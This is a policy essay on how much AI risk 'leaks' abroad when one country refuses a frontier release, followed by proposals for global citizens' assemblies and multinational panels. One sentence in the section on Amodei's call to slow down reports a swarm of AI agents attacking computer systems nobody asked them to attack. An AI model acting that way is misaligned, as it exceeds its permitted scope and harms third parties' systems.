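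Some stem-cell research moved abroad. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell biologist, left San Francisco for Cambridge in England in 2001. Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick found that American groups' share of papers on human embryonic stem cells fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004. But this fall doesn't show what fraction of the work moved, since Britain, Israel and Singapore were expanding their own programmes anyway.

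Much of the work continued in the United States with different funding or methods. Californians voted in 2004 to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research, and some universities built separate laboratories so that no federally funded equipment touched the restricted cells. In 2007 teams in Japan and Wisconsin reprogrammed adult human cells to behave like embryonic ones, which gave scientists a way around the ethical problem. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009. If a panel refused to let an AI company release a system, the company might similarly look for a safer design, but it might also look for a version that fell just outside the panel's rules.

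### The pause on virus experiments

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017. This case is closer to frontier AI in one respect, because an accident with such a virus could kill people all over the world.

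The pause stopped 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, so these went ahead with American funding. The government then replaced the pause with case-by-case review, under which it approved two influenza projects, one in Wisconsin and one in Rotterdam.

The pause also restrained work in the Netherlands, because the Rotterdam laboratory, among the best known in the field, relied partly on American money. A funder can influence work in other countries, where a regulator often has no authority. The United States has some comparable power over AI through the chips its companies design, though Chinese developers don't depend on American grants.

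Deciding which experiments the pause covered was difficult. In 2016 the NIH concluded that it did not cover planned work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which the agency partly funded through an American non-profit. In one of the later experiments, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. The NIH said that these viruses were too distantly related to the one that caused COVID-19 to have become it. Even so, part of the risk had continued with American support because officials had decided that the experiments fell outside the pause.

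The evidence that the restricted research shrank and changed form is clearer than the evidence that it moved to other countries. This case can't be used to estimate L, because the pause affected only 21 projects and there is no count of how many similar experiments other countries ran because of it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

For AI, leakage depends heavily on how soon a foreign developer can offer something comparable to the refused system. Most available estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. These estimates are a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

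*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on a common index. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December, Kimi still led the open-weight models and was by then 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

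Other measures differ. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. By contrast, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites an index on which Kimi outscored three leading American models in October and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5. Brookings says the best Chinese models lag by "several months or more". These figures all exclude models that companies have not released.

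The gap matters most for misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable system, so a second one adds little danger. If an equally dangerous Chinese model arrives later, an American refusal merely delays the risk. Suppose the risk from a system is spread evenly over two years, after which better defences make it harmless. The share that a refusal avoids is then the delay divided by 24 months:

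| Estimate of the gap | Delay | Risk avoided | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, at Kimi's release | 64 days | 9% | 91% |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | 4 months | 17% | 83% |
| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | 33 to 42% | 58 to 67% |

For open-weight releases, the remaining share could be close to 100 per cent. If a panel had refused Amazon Ergo, people could still have used a stronger Chinese model, which had been available for nearly a month when Ergo came out on 1 December.

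Accidents are different because each system can malfunction in its own way. If a Chinese model would have been released anyway, its risk is there whether or not the United States releases one, so refusing the American system removes the risk that system would have added. Only the extra Chinese activity caused by the refusal counts as leakage.

That extra activity needs chips, and Anthropic argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. According to The Decoder, its policy paper cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic attributes Chinese developers' strong results partly to smuggled chips and to data centres in other countries. It has also accused these developers of training their models on answers from Anthropic's models. If it is right, withholding an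 American system would also slow the developers who imitate it, and the delays in the table would be too short. Anthropic competes with these developers and has an interest in tighter controls on them, so a panel would want evidence from another source.

### Products and skills that developers held back

AI developers have withheld products from some markets. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU for about two months in 2023 after opening it to 180 countries and territories. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until spring 2025, citing EU competition law. In 2024, Meta's licence for its image-reading Llama models excluded people and companies based in the EU. These restrictions gave European regulators time to ask about privacy and competition, but they did almost nothing to reduce dangers that cross borders, because the companies had built the products and released them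 elsewhere.

Users can also get round a national block. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools that hide a user's location.

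A developer that withholds a model worldwide can still delay others only briefly. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University released a copy that August and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. OpenAI published the original in November. A frontier system now costs far too much for two graduates to copy, but Moonshot's 64 days was shorter than the graduates' six months.

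Moonshot itself is the best recent example of a developer holding back a dangerous ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, so the released version was still far better at hacking than the model it replaced. The cuts don't seem to have ruined it commercially, since it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

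A hacker could use a rival's model instead. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Moonshot's cuts therefore lowered the best score available in an open-weight model from 90.5 to 85.7, a drop of about half the 9.5 points Moonshot gave up. If risk rose linearly with the score, L would be about 0.5. But Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and it met that aim.

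### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei proposed three steps:

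1. Companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify it.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. That step makes a company easier to check but doesn't slow it down, so we can learn little from it about leakage. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

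President Trump rejected a slowdown. In remarks that Hendrix quotes, he said that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins", though he was willing to consider guardrails. Amodei also wants to stay ahead, but he argued that coordinated pacing could gain time without giving up the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Trump and Amodei disagree about how much the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

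The measured gaps suggest that the United States can't slow down much without losing its lead. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese ones kept their pace, a four-month lead would last eight months, and a ten-month lead would last twenty. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two". On most of these estimates, the United States would lose its lead before then unless China also slowed or depended heavily on copying American models. Trump's concern is therefore reasonable about a long slowdown by one country. It is a weaker objection to refusing a single release, which costs the developer some income but doesn't stop its research, and it doesn't apply to countries slowing down together.

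The Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss pacing at talks in September. The governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each side learn about the other's accidents, but neither has agreed to limit how fast it develops AI.

### What leakage rate to expect for AI

Frontier AI falls between steel and Bitcoin in how readily it would move abroad if one country restricted it. Make Sunsets could take its balloons from Mexico to the United States in a few suitcases, but a steelmaker cannot move a blast furnace that way. George and colleagues think AI data centres are less mobile than Bitcoin mining machines, but point out that a company can send computing work to a data centre in another country without moving any equipment. Customers would also look for a replacement, which could draw in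 foreign developers much as unclaimed coins draw in new Bitcoin miners. Some customers would settle for an older American model, though, so foreign developers would not be guaranteed a fixed amount of new business.

The carbon and mining figures apply best to the risk of accidents, which depends on how much extra activity a refusal causes abroad. For that risk, a leakage rate of perhaps around 0.3 is a sensible starting point. The figures apply poorly to misuse, because a single copied model could restore nearly all of the danger. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so if a third of the emissions move abroad, a third of the damage remains. For misuse, the current gap implies that 60 to 90 per cent of the danger would remain after a refusal.

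None of the evidence supports a rate near zero for a refusal by the United States alone, unless its rivals depend on copying its models. The rate could be above one, but if a third of the activity moved abroad, as in the mining case, that activity would have to be more than three times as dangerous there. Open-weight models might be that much more dangerous, because their developers can't recall them and, as Constantin notes, safety researchers have warned that their safeguards lag behind those of closed models. A panel would need tests of the foreign systems likely to replace the one it refused.

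## Proposals to give people in other countries a say over frontier AI

An American panel that approved a dangerous release would lack the agreement of people abroad, and one that refused it would need rivals to hold back too. Several writers think one institution could help with both problems by including people from other countries in the decision. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed a global assembly for AI alongside local ones. In 2024 Landemore described plans for a permanent global assembly that would cover both AI and the climate, but no global assembly has yet taken up AI.

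The UN has created two bodies that an assembly could advise, though neither can order a developer to stop. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement between countries (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

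### A witness between rivals

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed that a global assembly serve as a witness trusted by both Washington and Beijing, a role that has more to do with trust than with consent. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on Washington to back an international slowdown, but neither government wanted to slow down first. Landemore and Tang describe this as a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating but each risks losing out if it cooperates alone. The assembly would represent "humanity's diversity" and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

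Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how capable new AI systems could be. Evaluators would check the companies, and the assembly would question the evaluators and announce whether both countries were keeping to the limit. Under a lottery like the one in 2021, 23 of the assembly's 100 members would come from the United States or China, and most of the others would come from countries with little to gain from helping either side cheat.

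The assembly's members could not search a data centre themselves and would have to rely on evaluators, so a government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to believe the assembly. Much of the evidence would also be too sensitive to show to 100 people in 49 countries. The assembly would have to expose cheating quickly, so it would need to be a standing body whose members already knew the subject.

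Making the assembly a witness also does little about the lack of consent from people in other countries. A member from Lagos could help expose a broken promise, but the US and Chinese governments would have decided how much risk the promise allowed. The assembly could help set that limit too, but its members would then be judging compliance with a rule they had argued for, and the side that had wanted a looser limit might stop trusting them.

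### A consultation run through chatbots

Landemore's plan in Noema, published a month earlier, would ask the public what AI is for and what it should never be allowed to do. The answers would feed into a global constitution for AI, written in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to question hundreds of millions of people, and AI models turn the answers into a draft within months. The results are also broken down by region, so that disagreements remain visible.
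2. People from many countries discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the text.

The companies would start the process because nobody else can reach as many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Gemini had more than 900 million. The UN would convene the final assembly and keep the companies from owning the result.

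Landemore points to small precedents. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. That model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. In 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But a small team at Anthropic, with some outside experts, wrote the constitution the company published in January 2026.

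The plan has weaknesses, several of which Landemore admits. Chatbot users aren't a representative sample of humanity, and the models that summarise their answers could distort them. *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Landemore hopes that the later stages would correct such errors, and notes that many respected constitutions began by excluding women. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not officially available in China, so unless Chinese companies accepted Landemore's invitation to join, the first draft would leave out a sixth of humanity and one of the two countries whose restraint matters most.

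No court could enforce the finished constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which campaigners can cite against them. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of chips. That would worry European governments, which depend on other countries for chips and computing power, much more than it would worry the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. China is trying to make its own chips.

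People who tell a chatbot what AI should never do have also not said whether they would accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. Organisers could describe a particular risk and its benefits, then ask people whether they would accept the risk in return for the benefits. This would still only be consultation, but an American panel would learn far more about opinion abroad than it could from American polls.

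### The Citizens' Track at the UN

Other proposals would connect public discussions to meetings that governments already hold. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, set out five options for involving the world's citizens. Two were a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports, and an independent global assembly. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) summarises the other three:

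| Option | How it would work | Who would use the results |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed dialogue | Partners hold local discussions within a common framework, and a global report combines them | Local decision-makers, through the partners |
| Collective intelligence | Digital platforms support discussion among large numbers of people | Companies and policymakers |
| Commissioning body | Experts with a budget pay existing assemblies to discuss AI | Whoever already listens to those assemblies |

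None of the three proposals would need a new world institution. The commissioning body would be the cheapest to start because it could use existing assemblies, for example by asking a standing climate assembly to consider AI's effects on the environment. But it would be a poor way to decide on frontier AI, since discussion would be limited to subjects those assemblies were prepared to take on.

The Citizens' Track, launched at an official side event of the UN Dialogue in July 2026, develops the idea of connecting local discussions globally. Its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies and colleagues, 2026), asks funders to support community assemblies around the world and deliberation across borders. It also asks the people who run global AI meetings to create "docking points", where officials would hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. Rich Wilson, a co-author, helped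 to organise both global assemblies. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, the aim is a two-way dialogue, not just listening.

A docking point that obliged officials to reply would let a community in Indonesia ask why a developer had released a system and expect an answer. If the community only got ten minutes on a programme, it would be in the same position as the 2021 assembly, which had speaking slots at COP26 but little influence. According to Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*, companies, campaigners and academics who met during the Geneva talks found that UN forums on AI still don't show how outside contributions affect the outcome.

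The white paper also argues that public participation can break deadlock between governments and companies. The global assemblies offer little support for this, since neither changed a major government's position. The Citizens' Track consults outsiders and could put pressure on governments over time, but it cannot make two rivals hold back together. Its supporters are still building it. The campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, listed workshops in September to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Supporters also hope for a role at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva (Davies 2026, *Citizens' Track on AI Governance*). The second UN Dialogue may offer another opening, as its new co-chairs were still planning it in November. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, from the Center on International Cooperation, urges them to build it around the scientific panel's work.

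### Building a global assembly out of national ones

There is no list of the world's people from which to draw a global lottery, so the 2021 organisers relied on local charities. *Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) suggests selecting the members of a larger assembly from the members of smaller ones. Members of city assemblies could form a regional assembly, members of regional assemblies could form a national one, and so on up to a global assembly. The organisers would not have to recruit from scratch at each level.

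It is difficult to keep the lottery fair at every level. Halpern and colleagues require that everyone represented by an assembly has the same chance of sitting on it, and that each smaller assembly's seats are, on average, exactly proportional to its population. In any single draw, no smaller assembly may get fewer seats than its proportional share rounded down, so chance can't leave a large group without seats.

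Suppose India, the United States and Nigeria each have an assembly of 100, and together they form a joint assembly of 100:

| Country | Population | Exact share of seats | Guaranteed seats | Chance of one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 71.57 | 71 | 57% |
| United States | 342 million | 16.76 | 16 | 76% |
| Nigeria | 238 million | 11.67 | 11 | 67% |

The guaranteed seats total 98, and a lottery gives the last two to different countries with the chances shown. Each country's seats then go to randomly chosen members of its own assembly. An American has a 1-in-3.42-million chance of getting into the American assembly and then, on average, a 16.76 per cent chance of being chosen from it for a seat, or 1 in 20.4 million overall. A Nigerian has a better chance of getting into Nigeria's assembly, because the country is smaller, but a worse chance of then being chosen for a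 seat, and has the same overall chance.

The method becomes harder when people belong to several assemblies, for example one for their country and one for nurses. A Nigerian nurse could then reach the joint assembly through either one, which would be an unfair advantage. Halpern and colleagues address this by splitting the nurse's weight between the groups and coordinating the draws. They prove that their method can do this for regions combined with topics, though a group may get one seat fewer than its rounded-down share. They have no proof for more complex networks, but a computer search found a fair lottery for all but 15 of 6,400 randomly generated cases. The search didn't finish in those 15.

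Whether people have equal chances at every level depends on who is counted in the population. In a federated assembly, people sign up for the lowest-level groups. If 10 million Americans and 100,000 Nigerians signed up, Americans would get about 99 of 100 seats allocated by sign-ups. Organisers could use census figures instead, but a country without an assembly would still have no members to send. Small countries would also have no guaranteed seat in a worldwide assembly of 100, where each seat represents 82 million people. A regional level would help, since an East African assembly representing 500 million people, for instance, would be guaranteed six seats.

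Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to set up and fund the assemblies. Their paper is about how to select members and leaves open what power the assemblies would have. If American and Chinese law each gave a national assembly power over AI releases, a joint assembly could agree on a common limit, and its members could take that limit back to both countries for approval. That would provide a way to restrain releases as well as represent people. Without such laws, federation would produce a fairer sample of the world's people, but the joint assembly's decisions would not bind anyone.

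### Meta's community forums

The largest trials of deliberation across borders came from a company. Meta introduced its community forums as "a new method for making decisions" in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022). They are deliberative polls, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has been a partner in all four:

| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
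|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 32 countries | 6,488 | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality |
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for AI chatbots |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How AI agents should treat users |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How people should use AI agents |

Meta works with Stanford and polling firms to recruit a representative sample in each country, and helps participants who lack the necessary technology. This is sounder than asking a local charity to find candidates. The 2022 forum had about 200 people per country, enough to estimate national opinion to within about 7 percentage points if the samples were random. The number of participants has fallen with each forum since, and none of the three forums on AI included China.

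About 60 per cent of participants in the forum on chatbots had used ChatGPT. Those who hadn't were generally more cautious and, for example, much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that this gap usually narrowed as both groups changed their minds. Participants in every country rated the event at least 8 out of 10. *Metaverse Community Forum*, Stanford's analysis of the 2022 forum, concludes that global deliberation is "entirely feasible". The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that ran forums for Meta, says they produced concrete recommendations.

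The effect on Meta's policies is much harder to establish. Meta chose the subject of the 2022 forum so that participants could advise on products such as Horizon Worlds, its virtual-reality service. The published results measure how participants' opinions changed, but they don't show whether Meta acted on those opinions or would have done the same anyway. Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash joined Meta for the 2025 forum, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. A shared forum makes it harder for one company to hide an awkward result, but the participants still had no power over any of the six companies.

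The forums' questions were also much easier than the one an AI panel would face. Meta looks for subjects that affect a whole category of products, so whether to approve a particular release would not qualify. None of the forums asked participants to accept a risk of death. But they show that a company or government could consult thousands of people abroad while an American panel met, and give both groups the same briefing. The panel could then see how opinion abroad changes once people have studied the question.

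### The case for keeping participation local

*The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz, argues that money for a global assembly on AI would do more good if spent on local and regional engagement. Verhulst co-founded GovLab, which studies new ways to govern, and Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies. They object that no global public authority "with teeth" exists and that the 2021 assembly's declaration was too general to act on.

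Verhulst and Chwalisz call their alternative AI localism. They argue that people who live with an AI system know how it affects their hospital or school and can see whether officials act on what they say. They therefore want local and regional assemblies, assemblies attached to EU lawmaking, and training for participants. GovLab's database lists 153 local initiatives on AI. Verhulst and Chwalisz don't reject global governance, but they think it should draw on local work.

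This argument is convincing for most uses of AI. A city can decide whether its clinics use a diagnostic system, and patients elsewhere hardly need a vote. Verhulst and Chwalisz also think that local discussion can earn a "social license", a community's informal consent. But a city can only give that consent for risks that stay within it. If a system could help someone start a pandemic, people in Lagos would share the risk, and approval in Chicago would not amount to their consent.

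Local power is also weak against a developer that can move elsewhere. The position paper *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists "jurisdictional arbitrage", in which companies take advantage of differences between countries' rules, among the obstacles to steering AI. A global assembly that cannot enforce its decisions has the same weakness, so Verhulst and Chwalisz are right to ask who would carry them out. The best reply is to start with governments that can enforce decisions at home and have them agree on a common rule, which is close to federation.

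### Company money and authoritarian governments

A company that pays for a consultation can influence it without falsifying anything, by choosing a question that suits it or by holding the event after it has designed the product. Participants in Meta's 2022 forum moved towards letting the platform do more about bullying, which also gave Meta more authority. Landemore replies that governments are moving too slowly and that nobody else has the companies' reach. That justifies using their software and money, but not letting them write the questions. Companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body, such as the commissioning body that Connected by Data described, could choose the subject, briefing and date.

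Authoritarian governments are a harder problem. A Saudi participant could probably discuss the manners of an AI agent without much fear, but a Chinese member of a global assembly who called for foreign inspections of Chinese data centres would be taking a serious risk. Hosts in authoritarian countries struggled to recruit strangers in 2021, and a government could choose the candidates itself.

Pressure on one delegation could change the result. If fear made all 18 Chinese members of an assembly like the 2021 one vote the same way, they could decide any question on which the other 82 were split more evenly than 50 to 32. Secret ballots and publishing votes by region instead of by country would help, but neither would protect someone who had to speak on a monitored internet connection.

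Leaving these countries out would silence people who already have little say, and an assembly without Chinese members could hardly reassure Beijing. Organisers could include them but report how the result would change without votes that might have been coerced. This is adequate for a consultation, because readers can judge the answers for themselves, but less so for an assembly with a veto, where a coerced vote could decide the outcome. For the witness that Landemore and Tang have in mind, China's willingness to let members speak freely would itself be evidence of how serious it was about cooperating.

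### Seats and witnesses on a national panel

Congress could also improve an American panel without waiting for a global institution, most obviously by giving outsiders seats. If it allocated 100 seats in proportion to expected deaths in the earlier example, outsiders would get 96 of them, and the panel would in effect be a global assembly. A more realistic number might be 20. If all 20 voted against a release, the panel could approve it only if at least 51 of the 80 Americans, or 64 per cent, voted in favour. Outsiders would therefore have real influence only when Americans disagreed.

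Congress could instead require a majority of both the American and the foreign members. The foreign members could then block a release however the Americans voted, a much stronger power than the German members of the Swiss conferences had. In both versions the foreign members would share in the decision rather than only advise on it, but their votes would not amount to consent by anyone else abroad.

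Foreign witnesses would be easier to arrange. Scientists, health workers and ordinary citizens from other countries could tell the panel what a release might do there, and members could question them. The hearing would count as **consultation**, provided that the witnesses could see the evidence and the panel had not yet made up its mind. Organisers should not choose all the witnesses, because they could pick only people who agreed with them. Foreign governments, unions and churches could nominate some, and a deliberative poll abroad could show whether the witnesses' views were widely shared.

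### Reasons and compensation

Congress could require the panel to explain its decision to people abroad. If the panel voted to approve, it would have to state how many deaths it expected inside and outside the United States, how much weight it gave to each, and what benefits it expected other countries to receive. Publishing this after the vote would only give people abroad better information. The panel would also be consulting them if it had to publish a draft, invite objections and answer the main ones before voting.

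The duty to explain themselves to people abroad might change panel members' votes as well as inform those people. In the Southampton experiment, people who expected to explain themselves to their own side competed harder. Expecting to explain themselves to the other side might make panel members more careful about harm to foreigners. The Southampton experiment did not test this, but an experiment on citizen panels easily could.

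Under a compensation scheme, Americans would pay people abroad for the risk a release imposes on them. In the example, Americans would owe each person abroad $100, or $786 billion in all, for a release that brings Americans $100 billion. The release would not be worth the cost unless people abroad also benefited a great deal. If only Americans benefited and a catastrophe would do the same amount of harm, Americans could afford to pay only if the chance of catastrophe was below about 1 in 82,000.

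Paying in advance is much better than promising to pay afterwards, because compensation for 820 million deaths, at $10 million per life, would come to about 70 times the world's annual economic output. But someone would have to set the price of an advance payment. If officials valued lives in proportion to income, someone in a country with a twentieth of American income would get $5 for every $100 paid to an American, and endangering the poorest people would cost the least. Compensation also isn't consent unless people can refuse the money and avoid the risk. Nobody can opt out of a pandemic, so paying everyone $100 would make the release less unfair, but it wouldn't mean they had agreed to it.

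### Panels in several countries

Ten countries could each convene a panel, give it the same briefing and let it decide for its own people. The ten most populous countries contain about 57 per cent of humanity. If American law blocked a release unless the other panels agreed, their votes would matter even though the developer was American.

The voting rule would strongly affect the outcome. Suppose each of ten panels had an 80 per cent chance of approving a release, independently of the others. All ten would approve it about 11 per cent of the time, while at least six would approve it about 97 per cent of the time. A unanimity rule protects each country from being outvoted, but it also lets one government block a release for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute.

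Parallel panels come closer to consent than any other change to the national design. If Nigeria's legislature had empowered the Nigerian panel, the panel's approval would have a basis in Nigerian law, and Nigeria's government could formally agree to the release. That approval still wouldn't mean each Nigerian had consented, and the 43 per cent of humanity without a panel wouldn't have consented in any form. For their countries, the votes would only be evidence of what informed people elsewhere think.

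Panels in both the United States and China would also help restrain developers in each country if the panels' refusals were binding. The main practical difficulty is briefing the members, who would need to know enough about a system's dangerous abilities to judge it. Governments would not want to share those details with ten countries, some of them rivals. A shared team of evaluators could examine the system in secret and give every panel the same summary, but only if all the governments trusted the team.

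### Votes that depend on what rivals do

A panel could refuse a release conditionally, for as long as no foreign developer released a comparable system. If China adopted the same rule, each country would have a reason to wait for the other. This would address the fear that restraint only helps a rival, provided each country could check that the other was complying.

The condition for ending a panel's refusal would have to depend on which danger the panel was worried about. With a four-month gap between American and Chinese systems, a refusal that lapsed once a Chinese company went ahead would last about four months. If all 82,000 expected deaths in the example came from misuse, spread over two years as before, that delay would still prevent about 14,000 of them. But a panel worried mainly about accidents should not let its refusal lapse just because a Chinese company had gone ahead, since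 the American system would still add its own risk.

Somebody would also have to decide whether a rival had caught up. The refused developer would want to say that one had, and might even help a rival catch up by licensing its technology. The panel should leave the decision to evaluators whom neither the developer nor its rivals had chosen.

A conditional refusal can make people in other countries safer, but it doesn't involve consulting them or obtaining their consent. The panel could do more by approving a release on condition that rivals accept the same safeguards, or that governments representing, say, two-thirds of the world's people agree to it. Agreement from those governments would count as consent between states, though it is doubtful whether governments can consent on behalf of people who can't remove them. It would not cover the remaining third of the world's people, and American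 companies would fight the condition hard because other governments could use it to keep American products off the market.
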